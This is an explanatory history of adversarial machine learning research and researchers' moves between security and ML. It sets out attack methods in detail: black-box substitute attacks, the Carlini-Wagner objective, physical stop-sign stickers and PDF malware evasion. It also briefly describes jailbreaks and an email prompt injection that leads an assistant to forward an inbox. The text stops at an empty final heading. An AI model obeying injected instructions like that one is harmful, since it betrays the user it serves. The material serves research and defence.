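# How researchers moved between computer security and machine learning to work on adversarial robustness

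## The two fields and what counts as a move between them

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning system keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs or training data to make it fail. A spam filter needs it because senders reword their messages to get past the filter, and a face recognition gate needs it because an intruder may dress to fool the camera. Two groups of researchers study the problem, and each brought the working habits of its original field. One group trained in systems and network security, which protects programs, computers and networks from deliberate misuse, and later took up machine learning. The other trained in machine learning, which deals with programs that learn their behaviour from data, and later took up security methods.

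### What security training teaches

Security students start with the attacker. In *Security Principles*, the first chapter of the textbook for Berkeley's computer security course, Wagner, Weaver and colleagues (2021) tell them to know their threat model before anything else. A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. By default, the chapter assumes an attacker who can probe a system without anyone noticing, knows roughly what software it runs, and has patience and luck. If an attack works once in a million attempts, he will make a million attempts. A failure rate that an engineer would call negligible is therefore not enough on its own to show that a system is secure.

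Students also learn to assume that the attacker knows the design. This is Shannon's maxim, and *Security Principles* pairs it with a rule from cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a cipher must stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The owner can replace a leaked key far more easily than every copy of the software. Security people call relying on a secret design "security through obscurity", and they have seen it fail often. They don't demand perfect protection, since nobody should put a $100 lock on a $1 item, but they judge a system by the worst failure that is at all plausible, under assumptions that favour the attacker. The slides for a security course at UC Santa Barbara list "adversarial thinking" among the skills to acquire, which means asking what happens if one does something the designers never thought of.

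In computer security, a working attack is a publishable result in itself. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted attacks and defences among the works cited by 16 overview papers on AI security. Works from security venues included 189 attacks and 90 defences, while those from AI venues included 332 and 297. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main general machine learning conferences, defences slightly outnumbered attacks. The sample includes only works that the overviews cite, and all 16 overviews appeared at security and privacy venues. The difference between the fields is also not uniform, since CVPR, a computer vision conference, leans further towards attacks (4.6 to 1) than any of the four big security conferences. Part of Zhang's explanation is that an attacker can support a claim with a single instance, whereas a defender's claim implicitly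 covers every attack that anyone might try.

Publishing an attack on a product in use can also help criminals, so security researchers practise coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker of the flawed system privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop that Georgetown and Stanford research centres held in July 2022, describes the systems that support this practice, including a public catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifier and a system for scoring the severity of flaws. These systems suit flaws that a vendor can patch, but a flaw in a trained model may require retraining or have no complete fix.

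### What machine learning training teaches

An introductory machine learning course usually doesn't consider an attacker. The student fits a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, to examples. A training program changes the numbers step by step, each time following the slope, or gradient, of an error score downwards. Because a model may memorise its examples, the student tests it on data held back from training. Yarin Gal, in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, calls this train-test split perhaps the most important rule in the field, one that every first-year undergraduate learns.

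A test on held-out data predicts performance in use only if the training examples, the test examples and the cases that turn up later all come independently from the same distribution. Machine learning researchers call this the i.i.d. assumption, for independent and identically distributed. When it holds, a classifier that gets 100 of 10,000 held-out photographs wrong has a true error rate of about 1% on photographs of that kind, give or take a fifth of a percentage point. The machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow (2018) recalled in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote at a security workshop, that the field struggled even under this assumption until about 2013, when models began to match people on several standard tasks. Before then, mistakes were so common that few researchers found it interesting that someone could cause one deliberately.

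In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt reduces the benchmark to a recipe: split the data, allow anything on the training set, rank models on the test set and let their builders compete. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new method now depends largely on whether it beats the best existing score. Work moves quickly because researchers share what they make. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, David Donoho (2023) attributes the field's progress over the previous decade to how easily researchers could find out what others had done and build directly on it. Anyone with an improvement has good reason to release it before a rival posts a higher score.

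Not everyone who builds machine learning models has studied security. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. Of the 14 who described their education, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning and 6 had attended lectures or seminars on security.

### How an attacker breaks the same-distribution assumption

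Suppose a classifier that reads road signs from a car's camera has the 1% error rate above. Goodfellow points to two ways an attacker can invalidate that figure. Attackers can choose unusual inputs, such as a stop sign with stickers on it, unlike anything in the training photographs. They can also reuse an input that works. If they find one doctored sign that the classifier takes for a speed limit, they can put up copies at every junction, and the error rate is 100% for the cars that pass them. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, also a keynote to a security workshop, added that the usual design makes matters worse. Nothing checks the input first, so the classifier must assign every input to one of the categories it knows.

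An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Training follows the slope of the error downwards by adjusting the model's parameters. An attacker can use the same method to increase the error by adjusting an image's pixels while leaving the model unchanged. Goodfellow, who coined the term while co-writing the 2013 paper that introduced it, later argued for a broader definition. It includes a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag to confuse a model, even though nobody edited the picture. He also counts inputs that fail to fool the model, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

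Most research has kept to small alterations because a computer can score them. If the attacker may change no pixel by more than a small amount ε, the picture still shows a stop sign, the original label still holds, and nobody has to look at it again. A limit of this kind is a norm constraint: a cap on how far an attacker may change an input, measured by a mathematical distance such as the largest change to any pixel. Over *n* test pictures *x* with labels *y*, the ideal score for a classifier *f* would be

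$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

Here a classifier is counted as correct on an image only if it gets the image right under every permitted change δ. Researchers can't try every change, so they report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack. This is usually an upper bound on accuracy under all permitted changes, because a better attack may find a change that the first one missed. For attackers, the corresponding measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended result. Goodfellow called the contest under a norm constraint a toy game, clear and difficult enough for basic research but a poor model of real threats.

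An attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and black-box if the attacker can only query it. Papernot connected this difference to the security rule that a system should not rely on keeping its design secret. Hiding a model gives little protection because an insider may leak it. An outsider may also query it, train a copy on the answers and craft adversarial examples on the copy, many of which will fool the original too. He applied the same reasoning to gradient masking (also called obfuscated gradients), in which a defence hides the slope an attacker would follow but doesn't remove the model's errors. Someone who knows how the defence works can get round it with an adaptive attack, which is designed against that specific defence.

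Attacks on language models add two more terms. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, which the model follows against its user's wishes. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. For example, an assistant that summarises email may read a message containing an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Limits on pixel distance do not apply to either attack, since the attacker can write anything. Both succeed for the familiar reason that the developer tested the model on the kinds of text people were likely to send, and the attacker looks for other kinds.

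### What counts as a move

A claim that a researcher moved from one of these fields to the other needs evidence that an outsider can check. Four signs are available: doctoral training, publication venue, co-authors and employer. Doctoral training shows which field the researcher started in, and the other three show where they went. Any one of those three can mislead, so the claim is stronger when more of them point to the other field.

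Publishing in a second field is common. *Analysis of Computer Science Communities Based on DBLP* (2010) used a bibliographic database to trace 2,623 computer scientists with careers of ten years or more. Only about 29% had worked in a single area, and people typically published in more than one from the beginning. Researchers can also change venue while their work stays much the same. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) compared where 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing published in 2015–2020 and in 2021–2026. The share of their papers at general machine learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points, which Jurgens attributes more to changed conventions about where to publish than to changed topics. Jurgens also estimates that such a paper attracts 75–118% more citations than it would have at a language conference, which gives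 researchers a reason to switch venue without switching subject.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network study, prefers co-authorship to citation as a measure because people who write a paper together engage directly with each other's agenda. Employment is easier to trace but is weaker evidence of a move between fields. *Career Transitions and Trajectories* (2018) covers the moves of computer science PhD graduates between employers and between industry, academia and government, but such records don't show whether someone changed fields. A security engineer who joins an AI company to protect its servers has changed only employer. These signs can also conflict. When Papernot gave his 2018 keynote at a workshop attached to a leading security conference, his listed affiliation was Google Brain, then Google's machine learning research group.

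Researchers change field when the signs of which field they work in shift and stay shifted. Adopting a method from the other field is not enough. Many security researchers use machine learning as a tool, with mixed results. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), six reviewers read 30 such papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in every one. Machine learning researchers can also borrow from security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues complained that papers proposing defences mostly studied abstract games and had not described precisely what an attacker could and could not do. They were asking for a threat model, which a machine learning researcher can provide without changing field.

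People from the two fields may also write together without changing fields. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) documents a shared collection of attack software. Its 26 authors list 17 institutions, including Penn State, Berkeley, Google Brain and the security company Symantec. Papernot and Nicholas Carlini each list both a university and Google Brain, and a reader could not tell from that page alone whether they were collaborating or partway through a move.

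### The evidence on careers

Nobody appears to have published a census of moves between computer security and machine learning. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They labelled 3.7 million computer scientists by the subfield in which each published most in each active year, and counted 918,862 changes of label, of which 53.81% ended in AI. But their labels are AI, systems and theory, so security researchers who took up machine learning can't be separated from a much larger total. Someone who alternates between two subfields can also add several changes to that total. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 13 AI conferences and no security ones. The group moving between security and machine learning is also small. Musser and colleagues mentioned counts that put adversarial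 machine learning at under 1% of academic AI research in 2023.

The remaining evidence is about individuals: theses, CVs, company pages and first-person accounts. A thesis is dated and shows what field its author trained in. A CV lists a person's jobs in order, but that person chooses what to include. A company page confirms someone's employer and job title, though perhaps only while they work there. There is little evidence of why people moved besides their own accounts, often given years later.

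This record over-represents people whose move worked out, because they are the ones who get interviewed and invited to look back. Few people will trace the career of someone who left security, wrote two machine learning papers and returned. Individual careers can show that people moved between the fields and what they brought with them, but not how many tried. The famous cases are probably not typical either. Across computer science as a whole, Lu and colleagues found that the chance of moving into AI peaks around the 82nd percentile of researchers by number of publications and falls towards the top.

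## Security researchers who began attacking machine learning

Security researchers took up machine learning partly because their own tools had started to use it. An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. Experts traditionally wrote its rules by hand. Those rules often missed new kinds of intrusion, so several research groups proposed training the system on examples of normal and hostile traffic instead. That gave intruders something new to attack, because anyone who can send traffic to the network may be able to influence what the system learns.

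### The Berkeley taxonomy

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson, Russell Sears, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar examined what such an intruder could do. All five were computer scientists at Berkeley, and they presented the paper at a security symposium in Taipei. They considered an opponent who profits from breaking the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. In their terms, an intrusion targets a computer, while an attack targets the learning system that guards it. They sorted attacks by three properties.

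| Property | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker alters the training data | Exploratory: the attacker leaves training alone and probes or analyses the model |
| Specificity | Targeted: the attacker cares about one input or a small set | Indiscriminate: any input of a broad kind will do |
| Security violation | Integrity: intrusions pass as normal traffic | Availability: errors become so common that nobody can use the system |

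An intruder who feeds a detector misleading traffic until it stops flagging one particular exploit is carrying out a causative, targeted integrity attack. Training the detector to reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator switches it off is a causative availability attack. Trying variants against the finished detector until one gets through is an exploratory integrity attack, as are adversarial examples. In later work on image classifiers, and in the rest of this section, a "targeted" attack is instead one that forces a particular wrong label.

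The group described their defences as speculative. One was regularisation, a standard statistical technique that adds a penalty for complicated models. The training program picks the model *f* that minimises

$$\sum_{i}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda J(f)$$

where the first term adds up the errors on the training examples, *J* measures how complicated the model is, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A larger λ leaves an attacker less room to bend the model with doctored examples. It also reduces the influence of honest examples, and the group presented this as a trade-off that the designer has to make. They suggested moving the boundary between "normal" and "intrusion" slightly at random, so that an attacker who wants to push one input across it has to do more work, at the price of more ordinary mistakes. Other ideas came straight from network security. A sudden cluster of inputs near the boundary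 might reveal someone probing it, much as defenders spot a scan of a computer's open ports, and a defender could leave an apparent gap as bait.

They assumed, "as a standard security practice", that the attacker knows which learning algorithm the system uses. They were unsure how much hiding the training data helps a defender, since an attacker usually knows something about the problem already. They noted that with this knowledge, a few well-chosen probes could be enough to work out the model's state.

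Other researchers adopted the vocabulary. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a paper on corrupting the training data of a common type of classifier, divides attacks into causative and exploratory and credits the Berkeley group. In a later article, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used the taxonomy to plan attacks on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. By the time Huang, Joseph and colleagues expanded a 2010 workshop talk into *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Nelson was at the University of Tübingen and another co-author was at Microsoft Research.

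### Penn State: a defence and a black-box attack

Nicolas Papernot took up the subject as a student. USENIX's biography *Nicolas Papernot*, from his time at Penn State, lists his interests as computer security and deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Google gave him a doctoral fellowship in security. His supervisor, Patrick McDaniel, already worked in security and stayed in the field. McDaniel's publication list, *Books and Book Chapters*, includes a 2018 article on robust machine learning, written with Goodfellow and Papernot, alongside articles on attackers who share a cloud server with their victims and on the safety of connected devices.

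Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to protect image classifiers. A neural network that sorts images first computes a raw score for each category, called a logit, and then a function called softmax turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}(z,T)_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

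The temperature *T* is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probabilities more evenly. In defensive distillation, the designer trains a network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for every training image. The network might give a handwritten seven an 80% probability of being a seven and a 20% probability of being a one. The designer then trains a second network with the same architecture on those probabilities, at the same high temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the network is used.

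Papernot and colleagues tried to flatten the slope that attackers follow, and reported reducing it by a factor of up to 10<sup>30</sup>. The attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They assumed that the attacker had access to the trained network or a close copy, an assumption a security reviewer would expect. But they tested the defence with an attack they had devised earlier for ordinary networks.

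They then dropped the assumption that the attacker sees the network at all. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, treated a commercial classifier as cryptographers treat an oracle, a device that answers questions without showing how it works. Their attacker can send images and read the labels that come back, and has no large collection of training images. The attacker proceeds as follows:

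1. Collect a small starting set, for example ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a type of network suited to the task. The exact size and number of layers made relatively little difference.
3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train a substitute network on those labels.
5. Make new images from the old ones, add them to the set, and go back to step 3.

Random noise doesn't work in step 5, because the substitute learns nothing useful from it. The attacker instead makes each new image from an old image *x* by

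$$x+\lambda\cdot\text{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\big)$$

Here *Õ(x)* is the label the target gave, and *J<sub>F</sub>(x)* is the table of how fast each of the substitute's outputs changes with each pixel. Each pixel moves by a fixed amount λ in whichever direction raises the substitute's output for that label. This concentrates the queries where the output changes quickly and the attacker most needs to know the target's label. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

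The attacker then makes ordinary white-box adversarial examples against the substitute and sends them to the target. A classifier that the company MetaMind trained and hosted got 84.24% of them wrong, and models hosted by Amazon and Google got 96.19% and 88.94% wrong. Papernot and colleagues attacked only models they had created in their own accounts, and they told all three companies. Some defences of the time did not stop the attack, because defending the target does not protect the substitute that the attacker uses to make the examples.

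### Carlini and Wagner's attack on defensive distillation

Nicholas Carlini, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had more practice at attacking systems. His adviser was David Wagner, who co-wrote the Berkeley security textbook. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) wrote that he had spent the first half of his PhD getting good at writing attack papers. He told an interviewer in Latent Space's *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks* that for one paper he had shown that printf, C's routine for printing text, can in principle carry out any computation. In another project, he, Wagner and six co-authors made sounds that a phone's speech recogniser interprets as commands but people don't recognise as speech.

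In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a small change to Papernot's own attack defeated the defence. They found that the original attack failed because a network trained at temperature 100 and used at temperature 1 produces raw scores roughly 100 times larger than usual. They measured an increase in the average combined size of the scores from 5.8 to 482. If an ordinary network puts "seven" 5 points ahead of each other digit, each of the others gets a probability a little under 1%. If the lead is 500 points, their probabilities are around 10<sup>-217</sup>, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. An attacker who follows the slope of the probabilities then finds no slope, although the network's errors are still there. This is called gradient masking. They fixed this by dividing the scores by 100 before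 calculating the slope. With that and two smaller changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average.

The same modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that the comparison wasn't entirely fair, since they had adjusted the attack for distilled networks. In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that distillation reduced the effect of two existing attacks. The two results are compatible because a defence that stops an existing attack can still fail against a modified version, so defenders have to consider modified attacks.

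#### The objective

The July attack was an adaptive attack aimed at one defence. In August, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described a general one that needed no special adjustment for distillation. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *t* that the attacker has chosen, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta)\qquad \text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

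with

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner built a version for each of three measures in use: the number of pixels changed (*L*<sub>0</sub>), the straight-line distance between the two images (*L*<sub>2</sub>, which they squared in the formula), and the largest change to any pixel (*L*<sub>∞</sub>).

The second term measures how far the attack is from working. *Z* stands for the network's raw scores, and *f* is the gap between the highest score among the other labels and the score of the label the attacker wants. If the attacker wants an image of a seven to be read as "two", and the network scores it 12 for "seven" and 4 for "two", then *f* is 8. It reaches zero when the scores are level. With κ at 0 the term can fall no further, so the rest of the search goes into making the change smaller. Setting κ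 at 20 makes the search continue until "two" leads by 20 points.

The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. If *c* is very small, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged. If it's very large, the search settles on whatever change fools the network fastest, however big. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely worked with *c* below 0.1, and above 1 it always worked but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest value that succeeded, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each.

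They tried seven versions of *f* and three ways of keeping the pixels in range. The cross-entropy loss, which is computed from probabilities and which earlier papers had mostly recommended, did worst. It changed the image about three times as much as the best version did. The researchers used raw scores because probabilities made *c* nearly impossible to set. Near the original image, the slope of the wrong label's probability was about one in a million, while close to a successful adversarial example it was about a half. A *c* big enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too big by the end. Raw scores change at a nearly constant rate, so a single value of *c* works throughout.

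The condition on the right says that every pixel must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Cutting off values that go outside the range can leave the search stuck, so Carlini and Wagner replaced δ with a new variable *w*:

$$\delta_i=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big)-x_i$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any *w* gives a valid picture and the search can move freely.

Carlini and Wagner had to adapt their attack for two of the distance measures. *L*<sub>∞</sub> counts only the largest change, so the search would shrink the change to one pixel, find that another had become the largest, and alternate between them. They therefore penalised every change above a threshold and kept lowering the threshold. Gradient descent can't minimise *L*<sub>0</sub> directly, so they ran the *L*<sub>2</sub> attack repeatedly, each time ruling out changes to a pixel that had contributed little,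 until the attack could no longer succeed with the remaining pixels.

#### The result

Against undefended networks, the *L*<sub>0</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub> attacks needed changes two to ten times smaller than those the best earlier attacks needed. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the *L*<sub>∞</sub> attack could make a network assign any chosen label to a picture by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change nobody could see.

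All three attacks succeeded on every image against networks protected by defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is fair for the digits, where the average *L*<sub>2</sub> change rose from 1.76 to 2.2, but for the CIFAR photographs it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, so the attacker had to alter the images noticeably more. Even so, 0.60 spread over a whole picture is very small, since turning a single greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of 1.0 on the same scale. They also tested whether a higher temperature gave more protection, as earlier experiments had suggested, and found practically no relation between temperature and the size of the change (a correlation of −0.05).

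Carlini and Wagner then broke the defence a second way, without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, with κ set high so that the network was very confident in the wrong answer, and tested them on a distilled network. Nearly all of them worked at κ = 40. Between two ordinary networks κ = 20 had been enough, so distillation made the attack harder but did not stop it. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence run a strong attack on it directly and check whether high-confidence adversarial examples from an unprotected model also fool it.

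#### Carlini's retrospective

Six years later, Carlini thought the paper's main message had held up. Earlier attackers had used clever rules to pick which pixels to change, and those rules were hard to adapt to new defences. Gradient descent was already used to train networks, so it was well understood and easier to adjust. He also believed the paper had helped make norm constraints the usual way to set up an attack, and he was pleased that it had compared its attacks thoroughly with previous methods, which wasn't yet common practice.

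He was harder on the rest. The optimiser, the 10,000 steps, the search over *c* and the tanh substitution each improved results by about 5%, but together they made the attack slow and difficult to follow. Plain gradient descent would have done almost as well, and a simpler attack called projected gradient descent, which other researchers published soon afterwards, became the standard. Two of the equations contained harmless errors. The attack had no name, which made it awkward to refer to. He also wished the paper had made clear that small changes to an input are only one kind of threat, because a real attacker can often change an input as much as they like, or invent a new one.

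### Dawn Song and the altered stop signs

Dawn Song co-wrote an early study of road signs, an input that an attacker can change visibly, with researchers from four other institutions. She came to deep learning after an established career in security. She took her doctorate at Berkeley and taught at Carnegie Mellon before returning to Berkeley as a professor, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dawn Song*. Innovators Under 35 honoured her in 2009 for BitBlaze, a system that finds security flaws in a program from the ones and zeros the computer runs, without needing the program's source code (*Dawn Song*). The MacArthur Foundation, which gave her a fellowship, described her as a computer security specialist. She said in an interview for *Heroes of Deep Learning* that she got into deep learning by designing her own reading programme on representation learning, the study of how networks come to describe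 their data.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Eykholt, Evtimov and seven others, the last of them Song, starts from a threat model in which the attacker can't touch the computer in a self-driving car but can put things on a road sign. The researchers assumed the attacker knew the classifier in full, reasoning that someone could take a car apart and reconstruct its software, and that future defences should face a strong opponent.

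A change to a real sign has to survive things that a change to an image file doesn't. The camera sees the sign from different distances and angles, it may not register very faint marks, printers can't reproduce every colour, and the attacker controls the sign but not the background. The researchers built these limits into the objective:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p+\text{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

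As in Carlini and Wagner's formula, one term keeps the change small and another pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer, *y\**. The mask *M* confines the change to certain patches of the sign. NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the patches contain colours a printer can't produce. The last term averages over many pictures of the sign, some photographed from different positions and in different light and some altered by computer, and *T<sub>i</sub>* shifts the patches to match each picture. To place the mask, the researchers first ran the search over the whole sign in a way that favours a few large changes, then ran it again inside the areas where those changes appeared. They shaped the patches like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing.

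The team put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their first classifier misidentified it as the sign they had chosen in all the lab images and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. For a second classifier, the figures were 80% and 87.5%. They also used one sticker to make Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier that they hadn't trained, label a microwave as a phone.

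The team had built both sign classifiers themselves, though, and a classifier only names a sign that has already been cropped out of the picture. A car's software first needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply from another group, states its finding in its title and thanks Song's team for sharing their data. Eykholt and colleagues said that detectors were outside the scope of their study, and mentioned that they had since extended the method to one called YOLO. The experiment is good evidence that adversarial examples can survive in the physical world, but much weaker evidence about what any particular car would do.

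### What transferred, what they had to learn and what stood in the way

Security training seems to have helped most with the attacker's side of the problem. The Berkeley group assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, and Song's team assumed a car's software wouldn't stay secret. Papernot's group thought about attackers in the same way, but the defence it proposed was still broken within a year, so a good threat model wasn't enough. Carlini and Wagner, by contrast, asked why the old attack had failed before giving the defence credit for it. They advised others to do the same, and Carlini's years of writing attack papers plausibly explain why they thought of it. That explanation is his own, however, and he attributed the paper's success mostly to luck. He thought that by 2016 researchers knew enough about adversarial examples to write clearly about them but had left plenty of easy ideas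 unexplored, and that deep learning had just become fashionable. He added that if he hadn't written the paper, someone else would have done it just as well.

These researchers had to learn machine learning itself. Carlini recalled that only a year before he and Wagner wrote the August paper, they were security researchers who knew little about it. Their recent inexperience helped them remember what a security reader wouldn't know, and they spent about the first third of the paper explaining the background. Papernot had help from a machine learning researcher, Goodfellow, who co-authored the black-box study. Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with Papernot's, using published code that they made 50 times faster, and thanked him for discussing their re-implementation of defensive distillation.

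They were less thorough with the literature. The August paper dates the discovery of adversarial examples to work by machine learning researchers in 2013, and Carlini later admitted that he hadn't read anything earlier, including papers titled "Adversarial Machine Learning". Huang and colleagues had used that title, and two of them, Joseph and Tygar, were at Berkeley, where Carlini was studying. He doubted that the earlier work would have changed his attack much, since the problems were different enough to need new methods. By October 2018 he was crediting it. His slides for *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2018) list a 2013 paper on evading classifiers, co-written by Blaine Nelson of the 2006 Berkeley group, first among the sources on adversarial examples.

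Carlini and Wagner had meant to send the August paper to AISec, a workshop on AI and security, because they thought the attack was too simple to impress anyone. When the workshop moved its deadline back, they noticed that Euro S&P, a more respected European security conference, had a deadline a few days later, and submitted it there. As Carlini remembers it, one early review was a single sentence telling them that this wasn't a computer security paper and to try a machine learning venue. Another reviewer found it uninteresting. They wrote a rebuttal, and a month later the conference rejected the paper. A few reviewers had liked it, but the final reviews said it had "no real insights" and lacked a clear reason for studying the security of machine learning at all.

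This is only the author's account, and he no longer has the early reviews. Security conferences did publish work on the subject. In 2016, Euro S&P published Papernot's attack on neural networks, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the leading security conferences, published defensive distillation. Whether a paper was accepted probably depended a good deal on which reviewers it drew. Another security conference later accepted Carlini and Wagner's paper, and by Carlini's count in 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper ever published at a security conference.

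According to the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, Papernot later co-created the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, a venue for work that falls between the two fields. He co-chaired its first two meetings, in 2023 and 2024, and has also helped to run the reviewing at both the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and NeurIPS.

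## Machine learning researchers who took up security methods

In 2013, three years before Carlini and Wagner's work, two groups of machine learning researchers independently published attacks that follow the slope of a model's output. One group, at the University of Cagliari, worked on pattern recognition, the study of programs that sort data into categories, and wanted to know whether a criminal could get a malicious file past a detector. The other, which included Goodfellow, was trying to find out what a neural network responds to in a picture.

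### Cagliari: from spam to malware

The Cagliari group took an early interest in spam. Around 2005, spammers started putting their messages in attached pictures, which text filters couldn't read. In 2006, Fabio Roli and two colleagues published a method for filtering this mail by the text inside the pictures. Spammers got past such tools by covering the pictures with random noise (Biggio and Roli, 2017, *Wild Patterns*).

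Battista Biggio joined Roli's department in 2007 and received his doctorate from Cagliari in 2010. In 2008 he, Roli and a colleague proposed randomising a classifier's answers so that an attacker probing it would learn less, an idea similar to the Berkeley group's moving boundary. He visited Tübingen in 2011 to work on corrupted training data. He, Blaine Nelson of the original Berkeley group, and Pavel Laskov wrote the poisoning paper that used Berkeley's vocabulary.

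The gradient attack grew out of a result by Nedim Šrndić and Laskov, who had built a detector for malicious PDF files and then attacked it. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear classifier, one whose boundary between safe and malicious can curve. They guessed that the curved boundary protected it, because an attacker would struggle to work backwards through the mathematics. Biggio and Roli recalled reading this and wondering what would happen if someone designed an attack for nonlinear classifiers. The gradient, or slope, of the classifier's score already shows which changes to a file would lower the score fastest.

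They tested the idea in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), which Biggio and Igino Corona wrote with six others, including Roli, Giorgio Giacinto, Nelson and the two Tübingen researchers. The paper appeared at a machine learning conference, but it opens its method with a threat model that sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and ability to change the data. If *g* is the detector's score, with higher values meaning "malicious", the attacker starts from a malicious file *x*<sup>0</sup> and looks for

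$$x^*=\arg\min_x\ g(x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

where *d* measures how much the file has changed. At each step the attacker moves the file a little way down the slope of *g*. If the file has now changed by more than *d*<sub>max</sub>, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the allowed region and continues from there. The attacker tries to make *g* as low as possible, because a defender could catch a file that only just passes by moving the threshold slightly.

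The detector used counts of about 100 keywords in each file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues allowed the attacker only to add keywords. They set each detector so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier almost every time. The nonlinear classifier that Šrndić and Laskov had trusted withstood more added keywords but also failed. An attacker who didn't know the trained model did nearly as well by training a copy on only 100 sample files labeled by the detector.

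Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool because the slope was close to zero for most malicious files, which stopped the attack after a few steps. Carlini and Wagner later found the same obstacle in defensive distillation, although this network had no defense. Biggio and colleagues gave the attack a direction to follow by adding a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used the gradient attack to show that detectors like their own were vulnerable after all.

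Biggio and Roli later complained that people dated the field from 2014, when the work on deep networks became known, although others had studied how to evade spam filters in 2004. They also disagreed with the newer researchers about what to measure. They argued that finding the smallest change that fools a model is a good way to study the model's instability, but that to test security, testers should fix how much the attacker may change, assume the attacker does as much damage as possible within that limit, and repeat the test with increasing limits. A plot of the results may show that the classifier with better ordinary accuracy fails sooner as the limit grows.

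### Goodfellow: a fast attack and a shared library

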